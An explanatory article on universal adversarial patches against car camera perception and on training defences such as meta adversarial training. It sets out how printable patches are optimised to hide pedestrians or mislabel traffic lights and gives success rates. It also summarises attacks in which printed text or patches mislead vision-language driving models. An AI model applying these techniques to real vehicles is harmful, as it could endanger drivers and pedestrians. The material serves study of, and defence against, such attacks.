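# Meta adversarial training against printed universal patches in driving perception

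## Printed patches and the camera perception of cars

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker prints and puts in a camera's view to make the software that interprets the image fail. On a road, the software might read a stop sign as a speed limit or report a red traffic light as green. A universal patch is a fixed pattern, covering a small part of the image, that makes a model fail on most scenes it appears in.

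Meta adversarial training (MAT) is a method for removing this weakness during training. It computes patches against the model throughout training, stores them, and trains the model on images that contain them. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the method and tested it on an image classifier and a traffic-light detector. The experiments used only digitally inserted patches, not printed ones, so it is unclear how well the results apply on real streets.

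### What the camera models do

Almost every modern car has a front-facing camera. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, list lane assistance, traffic-sign recognition and object detection among its uses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of traffic-sign recognition for at least thirteen.

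Camera perception in cars relies mostly on two kinds of model, classifiers and detectors. A classifier takes a picture of one thing and returns a label with a confidence, for example "stop sign, 0.97". A detector takes the whole frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, find and label objects in a single pass and are fast, while two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, are usually slower and more accurate. Traffic lights are hard for both kinds of detector because they are small in the image. In the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, on which Metzen and colleagues tested MAT, the average light fills a box of 11 by 23 pixels.

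A detection error does not necessarily cause a driving error, because a self-driving system processes detections further before the car acts on them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe how tracking links detections from one frame to the next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into braking and steering. Traffic lights usually get extra checks. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) notes that cars combine the camera-based result with maps and GPS, and often smooth it over time to suppress flicker.

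### From weights and gradients to a printed pattern

All these models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, engineers show the network pictures with known answers. A formula called the loss compares the network's answer with the right one and gives a number that is large when the network is wrong and close to zero when it is right and confident. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many thousands of times.

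An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. The weights now stay fixed, and the gradient gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. Moving the pixels uphill produces a picture that the network gets wrong. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ε the step size. Every pixel goes up or down by ε, depending only on the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that pixel. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a bird photograph that a network labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, which nobody would notice, makes the network pick a wrong label.

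The altered photograph is an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as an altered picture that changes the model's answer but not a human observer's, and that stays within a set distance of the original in human perception.

An attacker on the road cannot edit the image file, and a change of 4/255 per pixel is too faint to survive being printed and then captured by a camera. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones. An adversarial patch makes a visible change, replacing everything inside a small region with any colours the attacker chooses and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

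The printed patch also has to be universal, meaning that one pattern must work on frames the attacker has never seen. Someone with access to the image file could compute a new change for every frame, but a printed pattern stays the same as the car comes closer, the light shifts, or a van pulls into view. The attacker therefore optimises the pattern for its average effect over many pictures and positions.

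Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch* that a pattern meant for any scene must be far larger than an attack on one known picture, which can succeed by altering a single pixel out of 1,024. The patch that Metzen and colleagues added to traffic-light images measured 64 by 64 pixels, which is only 0.45% of the frame but about sixteen times the area of the average light in it.

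### Two founding demonstrations

Brown and colleagues at Google photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many pictures, with the patch at random places, sizes and rotations, rather than for that table. In digital tests on 400 random images per patch size, it was far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster. Anyone could download and print such a patch. However, on a phone app whose model they had not used to make it, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

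Their explanation was that a classifier must give each picture a single label, and the patch was more salient to the network than any real object. They therefore expected detectors to suffer less, reporting a toaster where the patch lay and treating the rest of the image normally. But Metzen and colleagues show an undefended traffic-light detector that, with a patch in the frame, reports nonexistent lights and misses real ones that it finds without the patch.

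In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign from fifteen combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre, and the classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" every time. They also filmed it from a car that approached from about 250 feet at no more than 20 mph, and the classifier read 84.8% of the sampled frames as "Speed Limit 45". A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

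These stickers work only on the sign they were designed for, whereas Brown's sticker can lie anywhere in the scene. In both cases one fixed pattern has to work for every view. For cars, the stop-sign result is limited because the researchers cropped each frame to the sign by hand, so the classifier never had to find it. When they used a random crop that still contained most of the sign, the success rate on the first classifier averaged 70%. They have since extended the method to a YOLO detector, which needs no cropping.

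Other printed attacks target different parts of a car's software. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that distort estimates of an obstacle's distance. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, Burbano and colleagues printed optimised text such as "Turn left", which a driving system built on a vision-language model treated as an instruction in 81.8% of their tests. Metzen and colleagues tested MAT only on models that recognise objects, so their results don't directly apply to depth estimates or written commands.

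### What attackers want, and how researchers score them

Attacks on a detector have one of three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack makes it detect an object but assign the wrong class, for example green instead of red for a traffic light. The names vary; Pavlitska and colleagues use vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling.

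The most dangerous attack goal depends on the object. For traffic lights, Pavlitska and colleagues set aside hiding attacks, because a car's stored map already shows where the lights are, and appearing attacks, because the false lights turn up in implausible places. They concentrated on changing the colour and tested printed red-to-green patches. Wang, Xie and colleagues, by contrast, tested hiding attacks in their study of commercial sign readers, since a sign reader that misses the sign fails at its whole function.

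Appearing attacks raise a further difficulty, because an attacker could put up a copy of a real stop sign, which would also fool drivers and so would not count as an adversarial attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that only 21% of the people asked took its own pattern for a normal sign, compared with 68% for a rival pattern that included the word "STOP". The paper concludes that the rival pattern does not generally qualify as an adversarial attack.

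In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and computes the patch from its gradient. Carmakers do not publish their weights, so an attack on a production car usually has to be a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the patch on a different model and hopes that it also fools the car's model. Morgulis and colleagues at first expected fewer than 5% of their printed signs to transfer, but they did fool a production car's sign reader on the road. Metzen and colleagues use "transfer attack" more narrowly, to mean attacking a model with patches found at earlier stages of its own training.

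Researchers score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of images, frames or trials in which it reaches its goal. The rate depends heavily on how the goal is defined. Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign to make the classifier label it "Stop", which happened in 11 of 15 photographs, a rate of 73%. In the other four, the label was "Yield" or "Added Lane". If any wrong answer had counted as success, the rate would have been 100%. Eykholt and colleagues also counted only views in which the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly, to exclude mistakes the model would have made anyway.

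Detectors need their own measures, such as recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. Suppose a street has ten traffic lights and the detector finds eight of them, with no false reports. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and its precision is 8/8, or 1. If an attacker then puts up a patch, and the detector finds the same eight lights but also reports two false ones on the patch, its recall stays at 0.8 while its precision falls to 8/10, or 0.8.

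Average precision combines precision and recall. One way to calculate it is to go through the detector's reports from most to least confident, note the precision reached at each real light, count zero for every light missed, and average over all ten. Without the patch this gives 0.80. If the two false lights are the most confident reports, the precisions run from 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5 up to 8/10, and the average drops to 0.51. If they are the least confident, it stays at 0.80. Software packages smooth this calculation differently, so the exact figures vary. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over the classes, such as red, yellow and green. It runs from 0 to 1, and both missed objects and false detections can lower it.

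Metzen and colleagues report both recall and mAP because a detector that detects phantom lights on a patch can keep perfect recall, so recall alone would make it look safe. A defence must also preserve clean performance, meaning accuracy or precision on images without an attack, because most drives will never involve a patch.

How useful a method like MAT is for a car depends on three questions. The first is whether training can remove the weakness, or whether a hardened model fails again once someone searches harder for a new patch. The second is whether results from digital tests, where the patch is written into the image file, hold in physical tests, where someone prints the patch and films it. Metzen and colleagues regard the digital attacker as strictly stronger. If they are right, their results would be a cautious estimate for printed patches. The third is whether a wrong detection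 still matters to the vehicle after tracking, maps, planning and control have all had a chance to correct it.

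## How a universal patch is computed and made to survive printing

### The attacker's objective

An attacker who has a model's weights can find a patch by optimisation. The quantity to maximise, in the notation of Metzen and colleagues, is the model's average loss on scenes that contain the patch:

$$\max_{\xi \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[L\big(\theta,\,F(x,\xi,r),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here ξ is the patch and S is the set of patches the attacker may choose from. The function F overwrites one region of a scene x with the patch, and the random draw r decides which region. In the traffic-light experiments, F pasted the patch up to 512 pixels to either side of the centre of a 1280 by 704 frame, and up to 282 pixels above or below it. As before, L is the loss, y is the correct answer and θ is the set of weights, which stay fixed. E is the average over all scenes and placements.

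Nobody can average over every street scene, so the attacker works with samples. At each step they draw a fresh batch of images and placements, paste the current patch into each, and compute the mean loss. Because F only copies patch pixels into the pictures, averaging the slopes at the pasted pixels over the batch gives the slope for each pixel of the patch. The patch then takes one step uphill:

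$$\xi_{k+1} = \Pi_S\left[\xi_k + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\xi\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta, F(x_i,\xi_k,r_i), y_i\big)\right)\right]$$

This is the fast gradient sign step from the previous section, with step size α, computed on N pictures at once. The new part is the projection Π, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. For example, if the red component of a patch pixel is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is 0.05, a positive slope raises it to 1.02 and the projection sets it to 1, while a negative slope lowers it to 0.92, which the projection leaves unchanged.

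The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) repeats the step on a single picture from a fixed starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point, and Metzen and colleagues use the name stochastic PGD for the version that draws new pictures at every step. The loop climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one, so Metzen and colleagues attacked each hardened model from several starting points.

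### Why a universal patch is weaker and costs more

Suppose an attacker faces two pictures and has three candidate patches. Patch A causes a loss of 5 on the first picture and 1 on the second, patch B does the reverse, and patch C causes 3.5 on both. An attacker who may use a different patch for each picture takes A and B and reaches an average loss of 5. If one patch has to serve for both pictures, the best choice is C, with 3.5. The same holds for any number of pictures:

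$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\xi} L\right]$$

The left side describes the universal attacker and the right side the image-specific one, who can exploit whatever a single picture contains, such as a half-hidden object or an unusual background. Metzen and colleagues note that, in their own method, a patch fitted to a single picture and position causes a higher loss there than a patch optimised over the whole distribution.

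A universal patch takes far more computation than an attack on a single picture. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network for each picture in the batch, so a five-step attack on one picture needs five such pairs of passes. When Metzen and colleagues tested their image classifiers, each universal attack ran for 2,500 steps on batches of 64 pictures, which makes 160,000 pairs. An attacker does this computation once and can then print the patch as often as they like, but a defender who wants to train against the strongest current patch would have to repeat it whenever the weights change.

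### Viewpoint and light: expectation over transformations

The formula above assumes that the model receives the patch exactly as the attacker drew it. On a road the camera sees it from the side, in shade, slightly blurred and at some distance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put these changes into the objective itself. Their method, expectation over transformations, looks for the pattern x′ that maximises

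$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big)\right]$$

where t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, T is the range from which the attacker draws it, and P is the probability that the model gives to the class the attacker wants. The attacker draws new transformations at every step and computes the gradient through them. This is simple for flat images, because rotating, rescaling and brightening only multiply and add pixel values. The original method also limits how far the pattern may depart from an ordinary picture, a limit that a patch attacker can drop. Brown and colleagues used a variant of this method for their toaster sticker. In the notation of Metzen and colleagues, the transformations simply become part of F and r.

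Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat pictures with randomly chosen target classes. The transformations rotated each picture by up to 22.5 degrees, scaled it by 0.9 to 1.4, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. On average, the classifier chose the target class for 96.4% of a picture's transformed versions. The researchers then 3D-printed two objects with optimised surface colours and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. It correctly labelled the turtle in 2 photographs and the baseball in 10.

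Making the attack robust to a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the picture. The textures that had to work from every side of a 3D object needed, on average, about a hundred times as much colour change per pixel as the flat pictures. A patch may already take any colour, so a wider range means a lower success rate or a larger patch instead. The method also doesn't guarantee that a patch will work outside the chosen range. A patch optimised for rotations of up to 20 degrees may still work at 40, but the attacker has no particular reason to expect it.

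### Fine detail: total variation

Cameras lose abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the loss grows with distance. If a patch 300 pixels wide fills only 30 pixels of the camera's picture, each camera pixel averages about 100 patch pixels, and a fine pattern turns into a flat blend. Attackers therefore add a penalty called total variation. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, give it as

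$$L_{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

where a is the difference in value between a pixel and its neighbour below, b is the difference between that pixel and its neighbour on the right, and the sum runs over the whole patch. In a single row, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 differ by 3 in total, while 0, 0, 1, 1 differ by only 1, though both rows hold the same amount of black and white. The penalty thus discourages fine alternation and still allows strong contrast between large areas.

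Digital measurements show little sign that the penalty weakens the attack, although in theory it should, since the best smooth patch cannot beat the best patch of any kind. Bagley and colleagues trained their patches with and without the penalty and found nearly the same average effect on the detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) even found that removing the penalty weakened the attack on the detector Faster R-CNN, whose mAP under attack rose from 0.29 to 0.38, while the results for two other detectors hardly changed. The likely reason is that the search seldom finds the best patch anyway, and a smoother problem is easier to search. Similarly, Metzen and colleagues sometimes got stronger patches when they filtered out fine detail.

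### Colour: the non-printability score

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a file can hold, and the projection step does not correct for this. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) adds a non-printability score to the loss for a printed patch that hides people from a detector. The score measures how far the patch's colours are from those a common printer can reproduce, so minimising it pulls each pixel towards a printable colour. Brown and colleagues did not use such a score, and suggest this may be why their sticker was weaker in print than in digital tests.

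In the one direct comparison, a patch trained with the non-printability score was stronger than one trained without it, even though the score limits the attacker's colours and should therefore weaken the patch somewhat. Bagley and colleagues tested the patch by Thys and colleagues, which later papers call AdvPatch, on the detector it was computed for. It lowered the detector's average precision from 1 to 0.25. A patch they trained by the same recipe without the score lowered it only to 0.45. They compared only one patch of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance.

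Two other approaches handle colour error without the score. Athalye and colleagues treated it as one more random transformation, scaling each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15, because the colours of their 3D printer varied from one print to the next. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed 50 colours, photographed them, and fitted a straight line for each channel to predict the observed colour from the printed one. Their attack was a translucent sticker on the camera lens, limited to ten blurry dots in ten colours. In a digital simulation, it cut a classifier's accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%. A patch shown on a screen isn't printed, so Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) left the score out in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*.

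### How the loss changes with the goal

For each of many candidate boxes, a YOLO-type detector computes an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains any object, and a score for each class. It discards boxes with low confidence and then removes near-duplicates. An attacker can raise the detector's whole training loss, which grows with missed objects, phantom objects and wrong classes, but this produces whichever failure is easiest to cause. To cause a particular failure, the attacker needs a more specific loss.

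A hiding attack usually lowers objectness. Thys and colleagues minimised the highest objectness score in the image, because once the most confident box falls below the threshold, the detector reports nothing. Lowering the class score instead can leave the object detected under the wrong label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that lowering the "aircraft" score tends to raise the score of another class. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) refined the loss to ignore boxes already well below the threshold, so that the patch is optimised only against the remaining boxes. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes another version, in which the attacker minimises the detector's loss for an empty label, as though the scene contained no objects.

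For an appearing attack the signs reverse, and the attacker raises the objectness and the score of a chosen class for boxes around the patch. The toaster sticker did the equivalent for a classifier. For a mislabelling attack, Li and colleagues write the objective as the loss for the true class minus the loss for the target class:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(\pi(x)),\,y\big)-L\big(f(\pi(x)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\right]$$

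Here f is the model and π is the function that applies the patch to the image. The first term pushes the model away from the correct label, and the second pushes it towards the wrong label the attacker wants. If the model is a detector, the attack must also keep the objectness score high, or the detector will miss a red light instead of classifying it as green.

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 achieve

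The newest attacks still use most of these parts. AdvAD, by Zhu and colleagues, optimises one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so that the patch depends less on the particular features of either, and it varies the weight of each detector during the search. It also applies small rotations and colour changes, adds a total variation penalty, and blanks out random squares of the patch during training so that the effect doesn't depend on any single area. AdvAD places its patch on the objects it is meant to hide, whereas Metzen and colleagues place theirs elsewhere in the frame.

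The table shows the mAP of three detectors on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with each kind of patch present. Zhu and colleagues list no value for unpatched images, so the plain white square and random noise serve as the baseline.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| White square | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| AdvPatch | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
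| AdvAD | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

AdvAD's lead over the 2019 design is modest. AdvAD's training included Faster R-CNN, while Zhu and colleagues trained AdvPatch only on a version of YOLOv5, so only the SSD column shows how both perform on an unfamiliar detector. The varying weights contributed almost nothing, since fixing them changed no score by more than 0.004. Despite the paper's title, these scores come from photographs of everyday scenes. Zhu and colleagues show example pictures of simulated driving scenes and printed patches but give no success rates for them.

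Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tested on seven driving datasets and questioned whether mAP measures how well a patch hides people. A patch on a pedestrian's chest often makes the detector draw several small boxes instead of one. None overlaps the true box enough to count as correct, so mAP drops sharply. But the detector still reports a person there, and a car could still brake. Their stricter measure counts an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

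The two measures can differ widely. Cao and colleagues trained T-SEA, an attack from 2023, on the detector YOLOv2 and tested it on Faster R-CNN using eight datasets, seven of them from driving. It lowered mAP to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for random noise. By the stricter measure, it succeeded on 26% of images, compared with 23% for random noise. Most of its apparent strength therefore came from fragmented boxes.

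Their own attack, P³A, uses a loss that multiplies the objectness, the "person" score, and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. It also pads some of the training photographs to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that people fill a smaller share of the picture, as they do in driving footage. It succeeded on 47% of images in the Faster R-CNN test. Averaged over the detectors used for training, it succeeded on about 55% of images from the driving datasets, compared with about 46% for T-SEA. In these tests every pedestrian wears the patch, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses at least one of them, so it has many chances on a crowded street.

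Patches seem to work much less well on driving footage than on the photographs attackers usually train them on. In a test by Bagley and colleagues on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, AdvPatch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 0.25. On the eight datasets of Cao and colleagues, YOLOv2 kept an mAP of 0.76 against AdvPatch, close to the 0.82 it reached with random noise. Much of the gap is probably due to pedestrians being small and distant in driving footage, though the tests differ in other ways too.

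For a physical test, Cao and colleagues printed the patch on A4 paper and fixed it to the chest of a person standing still. They filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The detector YOLOv4-tiny lost the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 12 frames for AdvPatch, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for another older patch. The 69-frame gap began only when the car was less than 4 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so it would have to start braking well before the patch took effect. The trial covered one person and one small detector, so it gives little evidence about other conditions.

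Bagley and colleagues addressed the effect of distance directly. They divided the patch into superpixels, irregular regions of uniform colour, and recomputed these at every step of the optimisation. Each superpixel takes the average colour of its pixels, so the gradient moves all of them together and the search can only produce coarse shapes, which survive blending better than fine ones. With about 4,000 superpixels, their two best patches cut the average precision of YOLOv2 on INRIA to 0.16 and 0.22. Dividing a finished patch into superpixels cut it only to 0.31, a weaker attack than AdvPatch without any division.

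To compare the patches under equal conditions, they showed each one on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The superpixel patches beat AdvPatch at most distances. Every patch tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but with large, unexplained jumps between distances. They also tried detectors not used for the optimisation, and write that the results were not good enough to report. This failure may matter more to carmakers than the gains over AdvPatch, because carmakers keep their weights secret.

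Some researchers now give driving scenes to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text. PhysPatch, by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), attacks such models. It computes a new patch for each image, which takes about two and a half minutes, so the patch isn't universal. The patch covers about 1% of the image, and in the digital tests each pixel may differ from the original by at most 16/255. The attackers can't access the weights of the commercial models, so they optimise the patch on three publicly available image encoders, making the encoders' output for the altered scene similar to their output for a picture of a stop sign.

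Guo, Jia and colleagues used 992 scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, none of which contained a stop sign, and asked each model which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o's answer matched the stop sign in 40.3% of scenes and Claude Sonnet 4's in 14.5%. The best earlier patch attack in the comparison reached 1.9% and 0.6%, respectively. The models tested were general-purpose ones from 2024 and 2025. The researchers left out models built for driving, which they considered too closely fitted to those models' own datasets.

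To help the patches survive printing, they added the total variation penalty, the non-printability score and random transformations, including rotations of up to 20 degrees and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25. They then tested the patches on four models in ten real scenes. The digital patches succeeded in 15 of the 40 cases and the printed ones in 8. On GPT-4o, the number of successful scenes fell from five to two. The sample is small, but the printed patches succeeded only about half as often as the digital ones, even with all three additions.

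## Adversarial training and why universal patches make it expensive

The simplest defence against a patch is to paste it into training images, keep the correct labels, and train until the model ignores it. This protects the model from that one patch, but an attacker can compute another against the new weights. Adversarial training instead computes attacks against the current weights throughout training.

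### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here δ is a change to the picture and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each picture, the inner maximisation searches for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. If that average came close to zero, allowed changes could fool the model on only a few pictures.

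In practice the two parts alternate. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues started from a random change to each picture, took seven PGD steps of size 2, and then made one ordinary weight update on the altered pictures. Each update therefore takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The update treats the altered pictures as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a small step that lowers the loss at the worst change also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

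The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner search. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step attacks, the networks adapted to the narrow range of pictures these attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. PGD seemed strong enough, because it reached very similar losses from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test pictures. The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack and 87.3% without an attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% without an attack after normal training, so adversarial training gave only partial robustness and reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

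### One patch for every scene

For a universal patch, the maximum and the average change places:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[L\big(\theta,\, F(x,\xi,r),\, y\big)\right]$$

In a universal patch attack, the attacker must choose one patch ξ before knowing the scene x or the position r. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker searches for a separate perturbation for each image, so training can run a few search steps on the current batch and ignore all other images. The best universal patch depends on all scenes, so a single batch cannot determine it.

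In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) used 10,000 gradient steps on batches of 100 images to compute one patch. They considered it infeasible to compute a new patch for every training batch. The CIFAR-10 training runs in *Universal Adversarial Training* by Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) took 80,000 weight updates. With 10,000 attack steps before each update, such a run would need 800 million.

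The trainer cannot compute the best patch once and reuse it, because the best patch depends on the weights. Suppose a reddish patch causes an average loss of 3.0 and a greenish one 2.8. If updating the weights against the reddish patch lowers its loss to 2.7 and leaves the other at 2.8, the greenish patch becomes the best attack. A trainer who keeps using the reddish patch is no longer training against the best attack, and a later attacker will find the greenish one. After an update against the greenish patch, the reddish patch or a third pattern may become the best attack.

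An exact solution would therefore need a complete search after every update, which Metzen and colleagues call intractable. But each update changes the weights only slightly, so a patch that was strong before it will usually still be strong afterward. Several of the methods that need less computation rely on this.

### Training on patches fitted to each picture

One way around the problem is to go back to searching for a separate patch for each image. Universal patches are never stronger on average than image-specific ones, so a model that withstands the worst patch on every image also withstands every universal patch. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, describe image-specific training as lowering an upper bound on the universal loss. However, the set S must contain patches, and for years researchers had mostly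 trained against faint changes to the whole image.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether adversarial training helps against the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had put on stop signs. They used a classifier for 16 types of American road sign and 40 pictures of stop signs, and optimised the colours inside the original sticker shapes for up to 1,000 steps. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label.

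They compared two established defences. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with the allowed change per pixel raised in stages from 4 to 16. The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label.

Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) is adversarial training with a small rectangle as the attack. The algorithm slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture, keeps the position where the loss is highest, and then runs PGD on the colours inside the rectangle. A faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries only those. On 32 by 32 pixel sign pictures, the rectangle measured 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the area.

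The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method. The second column covers clean pictures of all 16 sign types, and the other columns cover only the 40 stop signs.

| Training | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, whole-image changes | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
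| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| DOA, full position search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| DOA, gradient position search | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

The whole-image training had worked against the attack it was designed for. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8, the network trained this way still classified 87% of the signs correctly, compared with 25% for the normally trained network. It was weak against stickers because they are a different kind of attack. DOA's rectangles also differed from the stickers, which consist of several small pieces in fixed places, but the rectangles were evidently close enough.

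With 40 signs, each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, and DOA's score varied a good deal with its settings. With the square rectangle and full search, 7, 20, 30 and 50 PGD steps gave 85%, 79%, 90.5% and 88.5%, and one version with a 10 by 5 rectangle reached only 71%. All of these beat randomised smoothing's 62.5%, so the ranking looks sound, but "over 90%" describes only the best run. That run also lost six points of clean performance on the full set of signs, a large loss for a sign reader that will rarely encounter a sticker.

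Wu and colleagues simulated all the stickers by editing the image files, without accounting for viewpoint or printing. They regard their figures as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers because, like Metzen and colleagues, they consider a digital attacker stronger than a physical one.

They also tried universal patches on the signs. A patch covering 10% of the picture cut the normal classifier's accuracy to 59%, while the best DOA version kept 88%. At 25% of the picture, well beyond the size used in training, the DOA classifier fell to 59%. This attack was fairly weak, though, because they designed the patch with only 7,500 single-picture steps (15 pictures, 100 steps each, repeated five times), compared with 160,000 for Metzen and colleagues.

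### Letting the patch move

DOA fixes the rectangle's position before it optimises the colours. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimises both together. After each update of the colours, the algorithm tries shifting the patch by two pixels and keeps the shift if it raises the loss. The full version tries all four directions, and a faster version tries one at random. Half of the pictures in each training batch are clean and half are patched.

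The tests used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with patches of 8 by 8 pixels kept outside the centre of the picture. The attacker could fit a patch to each picture, move it in all four directions, and keep the best of 33 attempts with 100 or 1,000 steps each. The table shows the share of pictures that each model got wrong.

| Patches in training | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
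|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 98.8% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Random colours, random place | 2.0% | 79.9% | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| Optimised, fixed place | 2.1% | 93.9% | 10.1% | 85.1% |
| Optimised, random place | 2.1% | 16.4% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| Optimised, one direction tried | 2.4% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 62.8% |
| Optimised, four directions tried | 2.7% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 45.1% |

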